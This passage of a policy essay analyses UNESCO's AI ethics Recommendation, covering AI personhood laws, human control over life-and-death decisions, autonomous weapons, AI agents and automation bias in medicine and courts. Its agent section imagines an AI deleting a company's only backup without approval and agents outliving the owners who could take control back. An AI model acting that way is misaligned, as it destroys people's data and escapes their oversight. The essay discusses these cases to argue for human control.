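Argentina may become the first serious test of the ban. In May 2026, President Javier Milei sent the Senate a bill to create a corporate category for AI-operated businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). Stanciuc's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) reported in July that the bill still required a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. Under those requirements, a victim would still have a person to sue.

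Whether the bill conflicts with paragraph 68 depends on what would receive legal personality. Gestión's *Milei entra en disputa por su defensa en otorgar personalidad jurídica* (2026), which covers Milei's public argument with the writer Yuval Noah Harari over the bill, describes legal personality for companies that AI manages. ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026), an EFE news agency report, describes legal personality for AI itself. If the first description is right, Argentina could argue that it had followed the ban's wording, since companies are legal persons everywhere.

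Experts told EFE in September that the plan would turn Argentina into a laboratory of "artificial impunity". El Mostrador (2026), which carried the story, added that Milei had just promised AI companies "limited liability" at the UN. If that promise covers the companies in the bill, it would remove the safeguard that mattered most in July.

Some American states, by contrast, have legislated against AI personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists such laws in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024), and criticises them as "premature and too categorical". According to Didonna's *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers* (2026), a Missouri bill would declare AI systems incapable of bearing fault or liability and bar them from owning property or managing companies. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*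 (2026) counts 12 states with broadly similar bills since 2022 and also considers them premature. Brensing (2026) proposes bringing AI systems into the law through company structures, and is developing a pilot with limited companies in the EU.

UNESCO's ban is easier to defend than the American ones because it addresses only who is responsible for harm, not whether AI could be conscious. For now, AI agents without owners are too rare to justify giving every developer a way to avoid that responsibility.

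### What public oversight could require

An official who checks one file at a time can't see how often the system is wrong. Suppose 100,000 people claim a benefit and 1,000 of them are cheating. A system that catches 90% of the cheats and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claimants would raise 900 correct flags and 4,950 wrong ones, so about 85% of its flags would be wrong. Yet each file might look suspicious enough for the official to confirm. Someone has to examine the results as a whole, and this is the best argument for the "inclusive public oversight" in paragraph 35.

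*Regulators* have the clearest task, since paragraph 62 covers welfare systems like this one. A data protection authority could compare the flags with the results of later appeals and check whether the errors mostly affect particular groups. But paragraph 62 does not call for regulators to have the power to suspend the system. It also allows monitoring by "public bodies responsible for oversight" without requiring that they be independent of the ministry.

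*Parliaments* are important because liability rules usually need legislation, though paragraph 47's list of stakeholders does not name them and refers only to "policy-makers". A parliament could decide how to divide responsibility between the ministry and the developer, and question the minister about error rates. It could also ask for the assessment in paragraph 57, in which public authorities are to consider whether using AI is appropriate before choosing a method.

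*Citizens* can take part mainly through the ethical impact assessment. Under paragraph 53, the assessment should make citizen participation easier and include external review, and it should be open to the public "where appropriate". Paragraph 47 adds that marginalised groups should be able to participate meaningfully. In the welfare case, the ministry could consult claimants before buying the system and publish the system's error rates afterwards. A claimants' association could cite these paragraphs in a campaign, but the Recommendation gives it no power to require any of these measures.

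### How the claimant reaches a person

Public oversight may improve the system later, but the claimant needs the payments restored now. Under paragraph 38, the claimant should be able to request an explanation, learn the reasons for the decision and make submissions to the staff member who can "review and correct" it.

The word "correct" is the strongest part of this, because it means a call centre worker who can only repeat what is on the screen would not be enough. But the reviewer works for the same ministry, and paragraph 38 does not stop the ministry from appointing the official who confirmed the flag. It also sets no deadline for a reply and does not require payments to continue during the review, so a claimant who lives on the benefit could lose their home before winning the case.

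Paragraph 127 applies when a person deals directly with an AI system that imitates a living being. If the ministry answers its helpline with a chatbot that sounds like a person, the claimant should be able to ask for a human. The paragraph does not cover the fraud score, because the claimant never interacts with the system that produced it. Paragraph 127 therefore helps the claimant reach a person, but only paragraph 38 says that this person should have the power to change the result.

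Restoring the payments would not make up for the months without them. Under paragraph 55, states should ensure that harms from AI are investigated and redressed, including through remedies that companies and public bodies themselves provide. Paragraph 54 mentions redress across borders, which would matter if the developer were based abroad. To get compensation, the claimant would still need a national law that determines whether the ministry, the developer or both must pay.

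## When control may be handed to AI, and the rule on life and death decisions

A right to have a decision corrected cannot help someone who has died because of it, so the Recommendation also has rules about who makes decisions. Two are in paragraph 36 and one is at the end of paragraph 26, and they do not quite agree. The most workable reading is that a person should make every life and death decision, unless nobody could act in time and people can decide beforehand what the right action would be.

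### Three rules in two paragraphs

| Rule | When it applies | What it asks for | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceding control (paragraph 36) | "Limited contexts" | A human choice to hand over control | None, since the choice "remains that of humans" |
| Life and death (paragraph 36) | Life and death decisions | People should not cede these decisions to AI | Implied by "as a rule" |
| Final determination (paragraph 26) | Decisions that are irreversible, hard to reverse or "may involve life and death" | "Final human determination should apply" | None stated |

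Under the rule on ceding control, an AI system cannot enlarge its own task, and a company should not come to rely on software unless someone has chosen to. For ordinary decisions, such as the bank's small loans, a person can approve a policy once and let the system apply it.

The final determination rule in paragraph 26 is wider than the rule in paragraph 36 and lacks the qualifier "as a rule", so a system that fits an exception paragraph 36 allows but does not name could still conflict with paragraph 26. Because of the words "may involve", paragraph 26 also covers decisions where death is only a possibility.

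Under paragraph 140, readers have to treat UNESCO's principles as complementary, so a government can't just pick the rule it prefers. There are several ways to fit the two together:

- *Paragraph 26 prevails.* AI may advise on a decision and carry it out, but a person always makes it. This is the safest reading for the people affected, but it leaves "as a rule" with nothing to do, because every exception would breach paragraph 26.
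- *The exceptions carry over.* Paragraph 26 uses "should", not "must", and paragraph 11 accepts that principles can conflict. On this view, "as a rule" states openly what is true of both paragraphs. The drawback is that the exceptions would then also weaken the wider rule on irreversible decisions.
- *Paragraph 26 is about choosing a system.* It opens with "the choice to use AI systems and which AI method to use". The final determination could then be a person's decision to adopt the system, which would afterwards decide each case alone.
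- *Approval in advance can count.* A person could make the final determination for a whole class of cases by approving how the system will handle them.

The French and Spanish versions, both in the United Nations digital library, help narrow this down. In the French text, paragraph 26 requires that a human take the final decision ("la décision finale"), and the Spanish has the same meaning. Both translate "determination" in the principle's heading as "decision". This wording makes the third reading hard to defend, since choosing software months earlier is hardly the final decision in a case. It also counts against advance approval as the normal method. In paragraph 36, the Spanish "por regla general" matches the English, and the French "de manière générale" ("generally") is if anything a little looser, so the exceptions are not a mistake in the English.

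The two paragraphs are best read as making a human decision in each case the default, with advance approval as the exception that "as a rule" allows. This reading gives every phrase some effect. But it is an interpretation, and a government that preferred one of the other readings would have some support in the wording.

### What UNESCO left undefined

"Life and death decisions" could mean only choices that directly kill or save a particular person, such as firing a weapon. It could also include choices that affect someone's chance of survival, such as which ambulance to send first or how long a patient waits for a scan. The words "may involve" in paragraph 26 favour the broader meaning. On that reading, however, the rule covers much of the software in hospitals and on roads, and it would need many exceptions to be workable.

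UNESCO doesn't explain what limits a "limited context" either. The limit could be the task, the place, the length of time or the amount of harm the system could do. Software that only controls the valves of one dam is limited in task and place, but not in potential harm, because it could flood a town.

The most serious omission in paragraph 36 is that it gives no test for identifying exceptions and does not specify who may grant them. A ministry, a hospital or a software company could therefore grant itself one. Paragraph 57 offers a partial remedy, since under it public authorities should assess openly whether adopting AI is appropriate at all. They could use that assessment to record which exception they rely on and why, although paragraph 57 does not require this.

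### Scarce ventilators

Suppose a hospital has four free ventilators and ten patients who need one, and an AI system estimates each patient's chance of survival. If a person must approve each decision, the system can rank the patients, but a doctor has to decide who gets a ventilator. If advance approval is enough, an ethics committee could adopt a scoring rule before the emergency and let the system assign the ventilators.

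The committee's method treats patients alike, lets the public debate the rule beforehand, and spares an exhausted doctor from choosing among ten people. But the committee cannot foresee every case. One patient may have refused intensive care, and another may have a low score because of a disability that does not affect recovery.

The choice usually takes minutes or hours, and staff can keep a patient breathing by hand for a short time, so a doctor can look at the ranking, ask about the patient with the odd score and still decide in time. There is therefore little reason to make an exception. The Recommendation's separate rule on treatment supports this conclusion, because it always reserves the final decision for humans.

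### Automatic emergency braking

A car with automatic emergency braking uses cameras or radar to detect an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not. At 50 kilometres an hour, a driver who needs a second and a half to react travels about 21 metres before touching the pedal. The system is useful because it removes most of that delay.

If a person had to approve each act of braking, an automatic emergency brake could only warn the driver. Under advance approval, regulators can set a standard, the manufacturer can test the car against it, and the driver can choose to drive with the system on. The *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (2024) gives the example of a person taking manual control in an emergency to avoid a collision as a form of human oversight. Automatic emergency braking reverses these roles, since the machine intervenes when the person has failed.

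One can fairly read paragraph 36 as not covering automatic braking, because the software never chooses between lives and so makes no life and death decision. That reading works less well for paragraph 26, because a false alarm on a motorway may cause a fatal crash behind the car. Calling the brake a justified exception is more candid than claiming that nobody's life depends on it. The exception would not extend to software that chose which of two pedestrians to hit, since people have not agreed on the right choice.

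### A weapon that selects its own target

Gomes Beirão and Wouters (2024), in *Towards an International Legal Framework for Lethal Artificial Intelligence*, use the Red Cross definition of autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". If a person must approve each act, a soldier has to confirm every strike, which rules out autonomous weapons. If advance approval is enough, a commander could set an area, a time limit and a type of target, then let the weapon find and attack whatever matched.

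Advance approval could be interpreted broadly enough to include designing and programming a weapon. A report of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accepts these as ways for people to exercise control during development, but it also calls for control at every later stage. If programming alone were sufficient, almost any weapon would count as being under human control, because somebody programmed it.

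Gomes Beirão and Wouters take nearly the opposite position in discussing the "capacity for human determination" in the OECD's AI principles. A weapon could have this capacity if a person could intervene after noticing a malfunction, even if nobody had to approve its use of lethal force. They argue that this capacity may not be enough to satisfy human rights law. Outside war, the law permits lethal force only if it has a legal basis, is strictly necessary against an imminent threat, and is no greater than the threat requires. Someone has to judge this for each individual, and a programmer cannot know months in advance whether a particular person will be reaching for a gun or a phone.

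The need for speed is a better argument for removing human approval from some weapons than from others. A ship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond, and its defences fire at an object. A patrol looking for fighters in a town usually has longer, and the target is a person. Sparrow expected the pace of combat to push armies into dropping human approval anyway. But speed is also dangerous because, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AWS Guide for Diplomats* (2024), autonomous weapons on opposing sides could react to each other in unexpected ways and cause "flash wars", in which fighting escalates before anyone can override the weapons.

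Emergency braking meets both conditions for an exception, because nobody could decide in time and people can agree beforehand that the car should stop. The ventilator case does not meet the first condition, because a doctor has time to decide. A weapon that seeks out people to attack does not meet the second, because whether it should fire depends on facts that nobody knows in advance. Missile defence may meet both, provided that the weapon can reliably tell a missile from an airliner.

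### Why a person should decide

Critics of autonomous weapons rely most on the argument from dignity. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban, argues that such machines would kill without being able to understand or respect the value of a human life. Gomes Beirão and Wouters describe scholars who go further and hold that letting a machine decide to kill is therefore always unlawful. They add that the scope of a right to dignity is disputed. The Recommendation gives the dignity argument some support in paragraph 15, under which people who interact with AI systems should "never be objectified".

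The dignity argument applies better to weapons than to emergency brakes. A weapon that sorts people into targets and non-targets reduces a person to data and kills based on the result. Emergency braking involves no judgement of anyone's worth. Allocating ventilators by score falls in between, because it compares patients, but its purpose is to save as many of them as possible.

Accountability also supports the rule, though less than it first appears. Arguing for a ban, Human Rights Watch (2016) warned that autonomous weapons would create an accountability gap. Liability rules can close much of that gap for compensation, but not in criminal law, which requires a guilty person. Gomes Beirão and Wouters point out that the people who built or approved a weapon are only indirectly linked to a particular killing, which makes it hard for states to investigate and prosecute unlawful deaths.

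Paragraph 26 of the UNESCO Recommendation names irreversibility as the ground for its rule on life and death decisions. Irreversibility alone favours whoever makes fewer mistakes, human or computer, since a fatal mistake by either is permanent. It also supports a check before the act, because nobody can put things right later. A fault in software that every hospital uses can harm patients in all of them on the same day, whereas one tired doctor harms a few.

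### If the machine would save more lives

All of these arguments are weaker if letting the machine decide would mean fewer deaths. This objection also has support in the Recommendation, since under paragraph 121 states should endeavour to use effective AI systems to protect the right to life. A government that banned a life-saving system because no human approved its decisions would struggle to show that it had made that effort.

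Some engineers, including Arkin (2017) in *A roboticist's perspective on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, think that robots might eventually follow the laws of war better than frightened soldiers do. Police have made a related argument. When the San Francisco Police Department proposed a policy on lethal remote-controlled robots, supporters said it could save officers' lives. Gomes Beirão and Wouters note that the same reasoning applies to autonomous robots, which could also respond faster than a human operator.

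How many lives the rule loses depends largely on whether a person has time to decide. Suppose that 60 of every 100 ventilated patients would recover if a doctor chose who got the ventilators unaided, and 66 would recover under the software's ranking. Requiring a doctor to decide need not lose those six lives, because the doctor can see the ranking and follow it. Lives are lost only when doctors wrongly overrule it. With emergency braking, waiting for a person would remove nearly all the benefit, so the objection is decisive there but fairly weak for ventilators.

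For weapons, the main legal reply is that causing fewer deaths overall does not excuse an unlawful killing. Gomes Beirão and Wouters write that a death is unlawful if the force fails the tests of legality, necessity and proportionality, whether a person or a machine applied it. A police force could not defend shooting an unarmed man by showing that its robots shot fewer people than its officers used to.

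This reply does not rule out a machine that passes the tests more often than people do. Gomes Beirão and Wouters advise states not to use fully autonomous weapons "at least while such doubts persist", meaning doubts about whether machines can judge necessity and proportionality. The UN Human Rights Committee, which oversees a major human rights treaty, likewise opposed developing such weapons unless states had established that their use would respect the right to life. Better AI could weaken both positions, and AI has improved considerably since 2024. The dignity argument would not weaken in the same way, because it doesn't depend on the machine's accuracy.

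Other replies argue that a weapon that spares civilians in one battle could still lead to more deaths overall if it made wars easier to start. The Future of Life Institute argues that autonomous weapons are cheap enough to attract armed groups, which could use them for genocide. Human Rights Watch also held in 2016 that even the weapons' expected military advantages could create unjustifiable risks. These are predictions, but so is the claim that robots will kill fewer civilians. If that claim proved wrong, it would be hard to get rid of the weapons once many armies had them.

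A human in the loop may also be less of a safeguard than it seems. Gomes Beirão and Wouters warn that operators may trust a weapon's assessment too much and approve its choices automatically. They call for training and enough staff to prevent this. Without both, requiring a person's approval slows the decision and provides someone to blame, but saves few lives.

### How far the rule reaches weapons

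Since governments dropped "weaponization" from the text, whether the life and death rule still covers weapons is a matter of interpretation.

The negotiations offer evidence both for and against applying the Recommendation to weapons. A defence ministry arguing against it would start with the clause that limits the text to UNESCO's mandate. Most states took this limit to exclude international security when they refused to mention sanctions. But when a few states wanted more references to "peace, security and stability", the others refused because, according to UNESCO's rapporteur, the text already dealt with these subjects sufficiently, particularly in paragraph 5 and in the value of peaceful societies. Paragraph 5 includes the aim of "stimulating the peaceful use of AI systems". It would be odd to say that the text covers peace sufficiently but has no bearing on weapons.

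In 2017, COMEST, which advises UNESCO, recommended a complete ban on developing and using autonomous weapons, according to British Pugwash's *Report of COMEST on Robotics Ethics*. The states that negotiated the Recommendation did not adopt anything so direct.

Kaushik (2021), in *UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*, thought that "peaceful use" probably referred to AI in warfare but needed clarifying. Gomes Beirão and Wouters are more confident. They praise the text for addressing life and death decisions openly, and conclude that the requirement of final human determination "excludes the use of fully autonomous weapons", including in defence. They mention the mandate clause but don't treat it as an obstacle. Their conclusion rightly depends on paragraph 26, because paragraph 36 alone would leave a defence ministry free to claim an exception.

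UN Secretary-General António Guterres has separated the Recommendation from the subject of autonomous weapons more clearly. In 2019 he called machines with the power to kill without human involvement "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant", as Scoop reported. In a later speech, included in the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *United Nations and Artificial Intelligence*, he listed the Recommendation and a set of guiding principles on autonomous weapons as separate starting points for governing AI. He linked his support for a ban on lethal weapons without human control to the weapons principles, not the Recommendation. Governments still disagreed about such weapons in 2024, when the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* collected states' views on their potential benefits and the concerns they raise.

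The Recommendation applies more clearly to police weapons, because it names law enforcement among the uses that are sensitive for human rights. It may also be more useful there. Gomes Beirão and Wouters explain that new rules under the laws of war would not apply to police in peacetime. They found one recorded case of police using a robot to employ lethal force, in Texas in 2016. An officer controlled that robot remotely, so a person made the decision, as paragraphs 26 and 36 require. A robot that fired without a human decision would not meet that requirement.

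Whatever its mandate, the Recommendation covers only AI, and Gomes Beirão and Wouters note that some autonomous weapons apply force without using AI. The life and death rule would not apply to a simple sensor that triggers an explosion, even though it involves no more human judgement about the victim than a sophisticated one does.

### AI agents that act without approval

AI agents can take hundreds of steps on a task without human input. They were not in common use when states adopted the Recommendation, but its definition of AI includes planning, and paragraph 36 covers "acting" as well as deciding.

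Suppose an office manager asks an AI agent to free up storage space. The agent lists and compares the files, deletes duplicates, and then deletes what turns out to be the only backup of the company's accounts. Under paragraph 26, a person should have made the decision to delete the backup because it was irreversible. The life and death rule does not apply, since no life was at stake.

Requiring a person to approve every step would defeat the purpose of the agent. It would probably also fail as a safeguard, since a manager who received a hundred requests an hour would soon stop reading them. A person would better satisfy both paragraphs by approving the task and its limits in advance, then deciding separately on each step that would be hard to undo. Those steps can be hard to recognise. An email that looks routine may go to the wrong person, and a series of harmless changes can add up to one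 that nobody can reverse.

The "limited contexts" condition is harder for an agent to meet than for a loan program. An agent's context is limited if it may only sort a shared folder, but not if it has access to the manager's email, passwords and bank account, even when the job the manager gave it is small.

It can also be unclear who has ceded control to an agent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes many sources of an agent's behaviour. If that description is right, it may be impossible to find anyone who chose to let the agent take a particular step. Paragraph 36 requires such a choice, so an agent should not hand part of its task to another agent unless a person has allowed it to delegate.

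Checking an AI's results afterwards is no substitute for human control beforehand. *Agency and Architectural Limits* proposes that operators have a duty to verify results, which works for a draft contract but comes too late if the AI has deleted a backup. Leibo and colleagues imagine a harder case, in which an agent outlives the owner who chose to cede control, and no one is left to take it back.

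Paragraph 36 permits an AI agent to make hundreds of decisions in a row, as long as people chose to allow it, the context is limited and they remain responsible. Short summaries of the principle can make it look stricter on agents than it is. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) reduces it to "Maintain human decision-making, not just algorithmic", which would make such an agent suspect from the start.

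### No duty to build an off switch

The Recommendation's 141 paragraphs contain no explicit provision that developers should make sure a person can shut down a running system. "Termination" appears only as the last stage of a system's life cycle. The drafters knew of the idea, because the background paper of April 2020 mentioned COMEST's suggestion of an off switch for robots.

Some provisions come close to requiring a way to stop an AI system. Under paragraph 57, public authorities should prohibit a system whose adoption would violate human rights, and paragraph 127 lets users refuse to deal with an AI system that imitates a living being. But an authority can prohibit a system without having a quick way to halt it, and a user who ends a conversation does not stop the software.

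Paragraph 36 can reasonably be read as implying such a duty. The decision to cede control "remains" with humans or, more clearly in the Spanish version, "will continue" to rest with them. If people cannot reverse that decision, it does not remain theirs after they make it. Paragraph 26 supports this reading, because the office manager cannot make the final decision about the backup without a way to halt the agent before the deletion.

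An implied duty in a voluntary text is easy to ignore, so a state that wants AI systems to have an off switch would do better to require one by law. The EU's AI Act does this for high-risk systems, whose human overseers must be able to interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure.

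## Final human decisions in hospitals and courts

The Recommendation is most specific about human decisions in hospitals and courts. Its rules for both rest on the assumption that the person making the final decision will correct the AI's mistakes. Experiments with doctors only partly support this. Doctors often reject bad AI advice but also follow much of it, and they ignore enough good advice that some AI systems score higher alone than with a doctor.

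### "Always" for doctors, oversight for judges

Under paragraph 123(e) of the UNESCO Recommendation, states regulating AI for prediction, detection and treatment in health care should ensure that the "final decision of diagnosis and treatment are taken always by humans", although AI systems may assist.

The health rule's "always" is stricter than the "as a rule" in the general provision on life and death decisions. The health rule is also wider, because it covers every diagnosis, however minor. Read literally, the two rules would let a government make an exception for a missile defence system but not for software that tells a patient she has conjunctivitis. A specific rule normally governs its own field, so a health ministry can't easily rely on the exceptions that "as a rule" allows elsewhere. But paragraph 123 uses "should", not "must".

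Some medical AI already fits the rule badly. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes a trial in which a system screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking its results. It correctly identified 87.2% of the people who had the disease and 90.7% of those who did not. A state could call this screening and leave the diagnosis to the eye doctor who sees the patients with positive results. However, a patient the system clears may never see that doctor, so the software has in effect made the final decision. An insulin pump that adjusts the dose every few minutes raises the same problem for treatment, unless the doctor's original prescription counts as the final decision.

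Paragraph 123(e) reserves these decisions for "humans" without specifying doctors, so a patient who considers an AI system's advice and chooses a treatment could be the human who decides. This reading makes sense for treatment, which normally needs the patient's consent anyway, but less so for diagnosis, which few patients can judge.

The rule for courts is looser. Under paragraph 63, states should strengthen judges' ability to deal with AI and uphold "the principle of human oversight" when courts use it, including in their deliberations, but the paragraph doesn't require a judge to decide each case. A court that let software decide small claims and audited the results every month could argue that it had complied. That argument would be harder to make for long prison sentences, which need a final human decision under paragraph 26.

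Whether either rule protects anyone depends on how people respond to an AI system's recommendation. In paragraph 51, UNESCO asks states, companies and civil society to investigate the psychological and sociological effects of AI recommendations on people's "decision-making autonomy". Researchers have done much of this work in medicine, where they can compare a doctor's answer with the correct one.

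### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received the model's unaltered suggestions. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

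Doctors given unaltered advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those given flawed advice. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. Using the AI was optional, but about 70% of the doctors used it, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. Three of the six cases contained no planted error in either group, so the loss on the flawed cases alone was probably about twice the average loss. Because the trial had no group without AI, it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

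In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, some with an AI assistant and some without. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. They included the correct one 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% without it.

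When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not see it. The difference was not statistically significant, so chance may explain it. The unaided figure is a necessary baseline because difficult cases mislead both people and machines, and counting every shared error as automation bias would exaggerate the problem. One author works for the company that makes the assistant, which is a reason for some caution about the benefits.

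One remedy is to show doctors the sources behind an AI system's answer so that they can check it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. The doctors answered each question alone, then saw the system's answer with its citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones.

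The citations helped doctors accept good advice but also made bad advice more persuasive. When the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, doctors kept the correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for the AI's answer in the citations, but in only 8 of 23 if the citations seemed to support it. These numbers are small. The researchers also did not assign convincing citations at random, so the questions that had them may have been harder. Even so, the doctors who switched to the wrong answer had looked at the evidence before deciding, as an oversight rule requires.

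The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies that separated correct from incorrect AI advice. Incorrect advice often lowered performance, but experts and more confident doctors were less likely to follow it.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether people who supervise an AI system learn its faults from the results. In the experiment, 105 doctors each decided whether to give a drug to 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, and saw the outcome after every decision. An AI system labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were worthless, since 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered in both groups.

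The doctors nevertheless treated 89% of the patients in the first group and 56% of those in the second. They then rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the supposedly sensitive patients and 51 for the others, when the correct answer for both was 50. In a second experiment, the doctors failed to realise that the drug did nothing. They had no other information about the patients, so trusting the labels at first was reasonable. But a doctor who treats fewer people in one group also sees fewer recoveries there, so the results appear to confirm the label. In the first experiment, doctors' attitudes to AI had no significant effect on how often they gave the drug, so a hospital probably can't solve this problem by leaving the decisions to doctors who are sceptical of AI.

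### When doctors reject good advice

A doctor who makes the final decision can also overrule an AI system that is right. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors examined images of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases, they disregarded a correct AI suggestion and made the wrong diagnosis.

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians assessed ear images 1,300 times and initially disagreed with the AI in 499 cases. They were right in 379 of the 395 cases where they then accepted its recommendation, but in only 33 of the 104 where they rejected it. Overall, AI support corrected 384 errors, while 46 correct diagnoses became wrong. With a system this accurate, a doctor who insists on their own diagnosis will usually make the result worse.

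In a study of 227 radiologists, an AI model read chest X-rays more accurately than 78% of them, but the radiologists did not improve on average when they were given its output. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School, whose team ran the study, attributed this to "automation neglect", meaning that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports his account.

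Written cases show a similar gap. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some doctors access to GPT-4 and others only conventional resources. Sánchez reports scores of 76% for doctors with GPT-4, 74% for doctors without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) asked 101 American generalist physicians to write treatment and management plans for cases drawn from real requests for specialist advice. Doctors with access to GPT-5.4, a newer model than GPT-4, did better than doctors without AI but still worse than many AI systems alone. On average, they exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with the model, and they often left out valuable recommendations it had made. If they had included those recommendations, the combined plans would have beaten both the doctors and the AI,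 so the doctors were contributing something the model lacked.

Wu and colleagues also give a reason to keep the doctor for now. Depending on the model, AI advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. Omissions make review harder because a doctor who only checks the recommendations on the screen won't notice what is missing.

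Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues argued in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026 that AI alone may soon give better care than doctors, or than teams that doctors control, in five cognitive tasks. They called this "unsettling" but probable, according to epocrates, a medical information service. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists information gathering, diagnosis, choosing cost-effective tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease as areas where AI reportedly already outperforms doctors. Paragraph 123(e) reserves decisions on two of these, diagnosis and treatment, for humans.

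Most of this evidence comes from written cases or images. A patient in a clinic may leave out symptoms, and someone has to examine her. But if AI does prove safer on its own for some diagnoses, a health ministry could adapt only by ignoring a rule worded with "always", so "as a rule" would have been better wording.

### Whether doctors lose the skill to check

A final human decision is worth little if doctors who rely on AI gradually lose the ability to work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible polyps on the screen, and doctors look especially for adenomas, growths that may become cancer.

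Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, instead followed the same Norwegian doctors before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away.

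| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, each with more than 2,000 colonoscopies | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Colonoscopies | 1,443, all without AI | 5,013, with and without AI |
| What counts as a detection | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Rate before AI | 28.4% | Experienced 28.3%; inexperienced 31.9% |
| Rate with AI | Not in this comparison | Experienced 26.7%; inexperienced 39.5% |
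| Later rate without AI | 22.4% | Experienced 27.2%; inexperienced 36.3% |

Zhou points out that the patients in the Polish study differed in several ways before and after. The study also did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The Norwegian design is better because it compares each doctor's results at different times, though some of the inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase.

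The odds that a Polish doctor would find an adenoma fell by 31% after adjustment for other factors. For the experienced doctors in Norway, the odds of finding a polyp fell by an estimated 7%, but the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. A small loss of skill is possible in Norway, but one as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely. The two results may be compatible, because the Polish centres were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A doctor used to waiting for AI to mark the screen may look less carefully on days without it.

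The inexperienced Norwegians found more polyps with AI, but their own skill had not measurably improved by the end, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The case for widespread loss of skill is weak so far. A hospital that wants its doctors to make real final decisions should still have them sometimes work without AI and record the results, so that it can tell whether their skill has declined.

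### Judges with scores and drafts

Judges have long used statistical risk scores to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime if released before trial. Megan Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, studied more than a million criminal cases in Kentucky, where a 2011 law made such scores a mandatory part of bail decisions. Judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly, and the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits.

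*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2024) analysed a randomised trial in which judges received a risk assessment in some cases and not in others. The tool's recommendations did not make the judges' decisions on cash bail more accurate. Following the tool alone would generally have produced worse decisions than the judges made, with or without it. In these cases, accuracy as well as principle favoured leaving the final decision to the judge.

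These results are weak evidence about AI that drafts judgments. Risk scores are simple formulas, far weaker than current language models, and a judge can easily disregard a number. A draft comes with reasons, so a judge who disagrees has to find the flaw and write something else. The closest evidence is from a study by Chanda and colleagues, in which doctors usually deferred to a wrong answer when it came with convincing sources.

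Time pressure makes this worse. Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* reports that AI-assisted tools in Argentina have increased case processing by nearly 300%, to almost four times the earlier number. If the same number of judges reviewed them all, each case would get about a quarter of the attention it had before. The time saved on drafting might make up for this, but only if judges spent it on reading.

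### UNESCO's survey and court guidelines

Judges adopted chatbots before their courts had rules for them. DCAF's *Artificial intelligence and access to justice in fragile and conflict-affected situations* (2026) reports that 44% of the judicial staff UNESCO surveyed in late 2023 were using ChatGPT in their work. UNDP, the UN's development agency, adds that only 9% had received any training or guidance from their institutions and that 73% wanted mandatory regulation.

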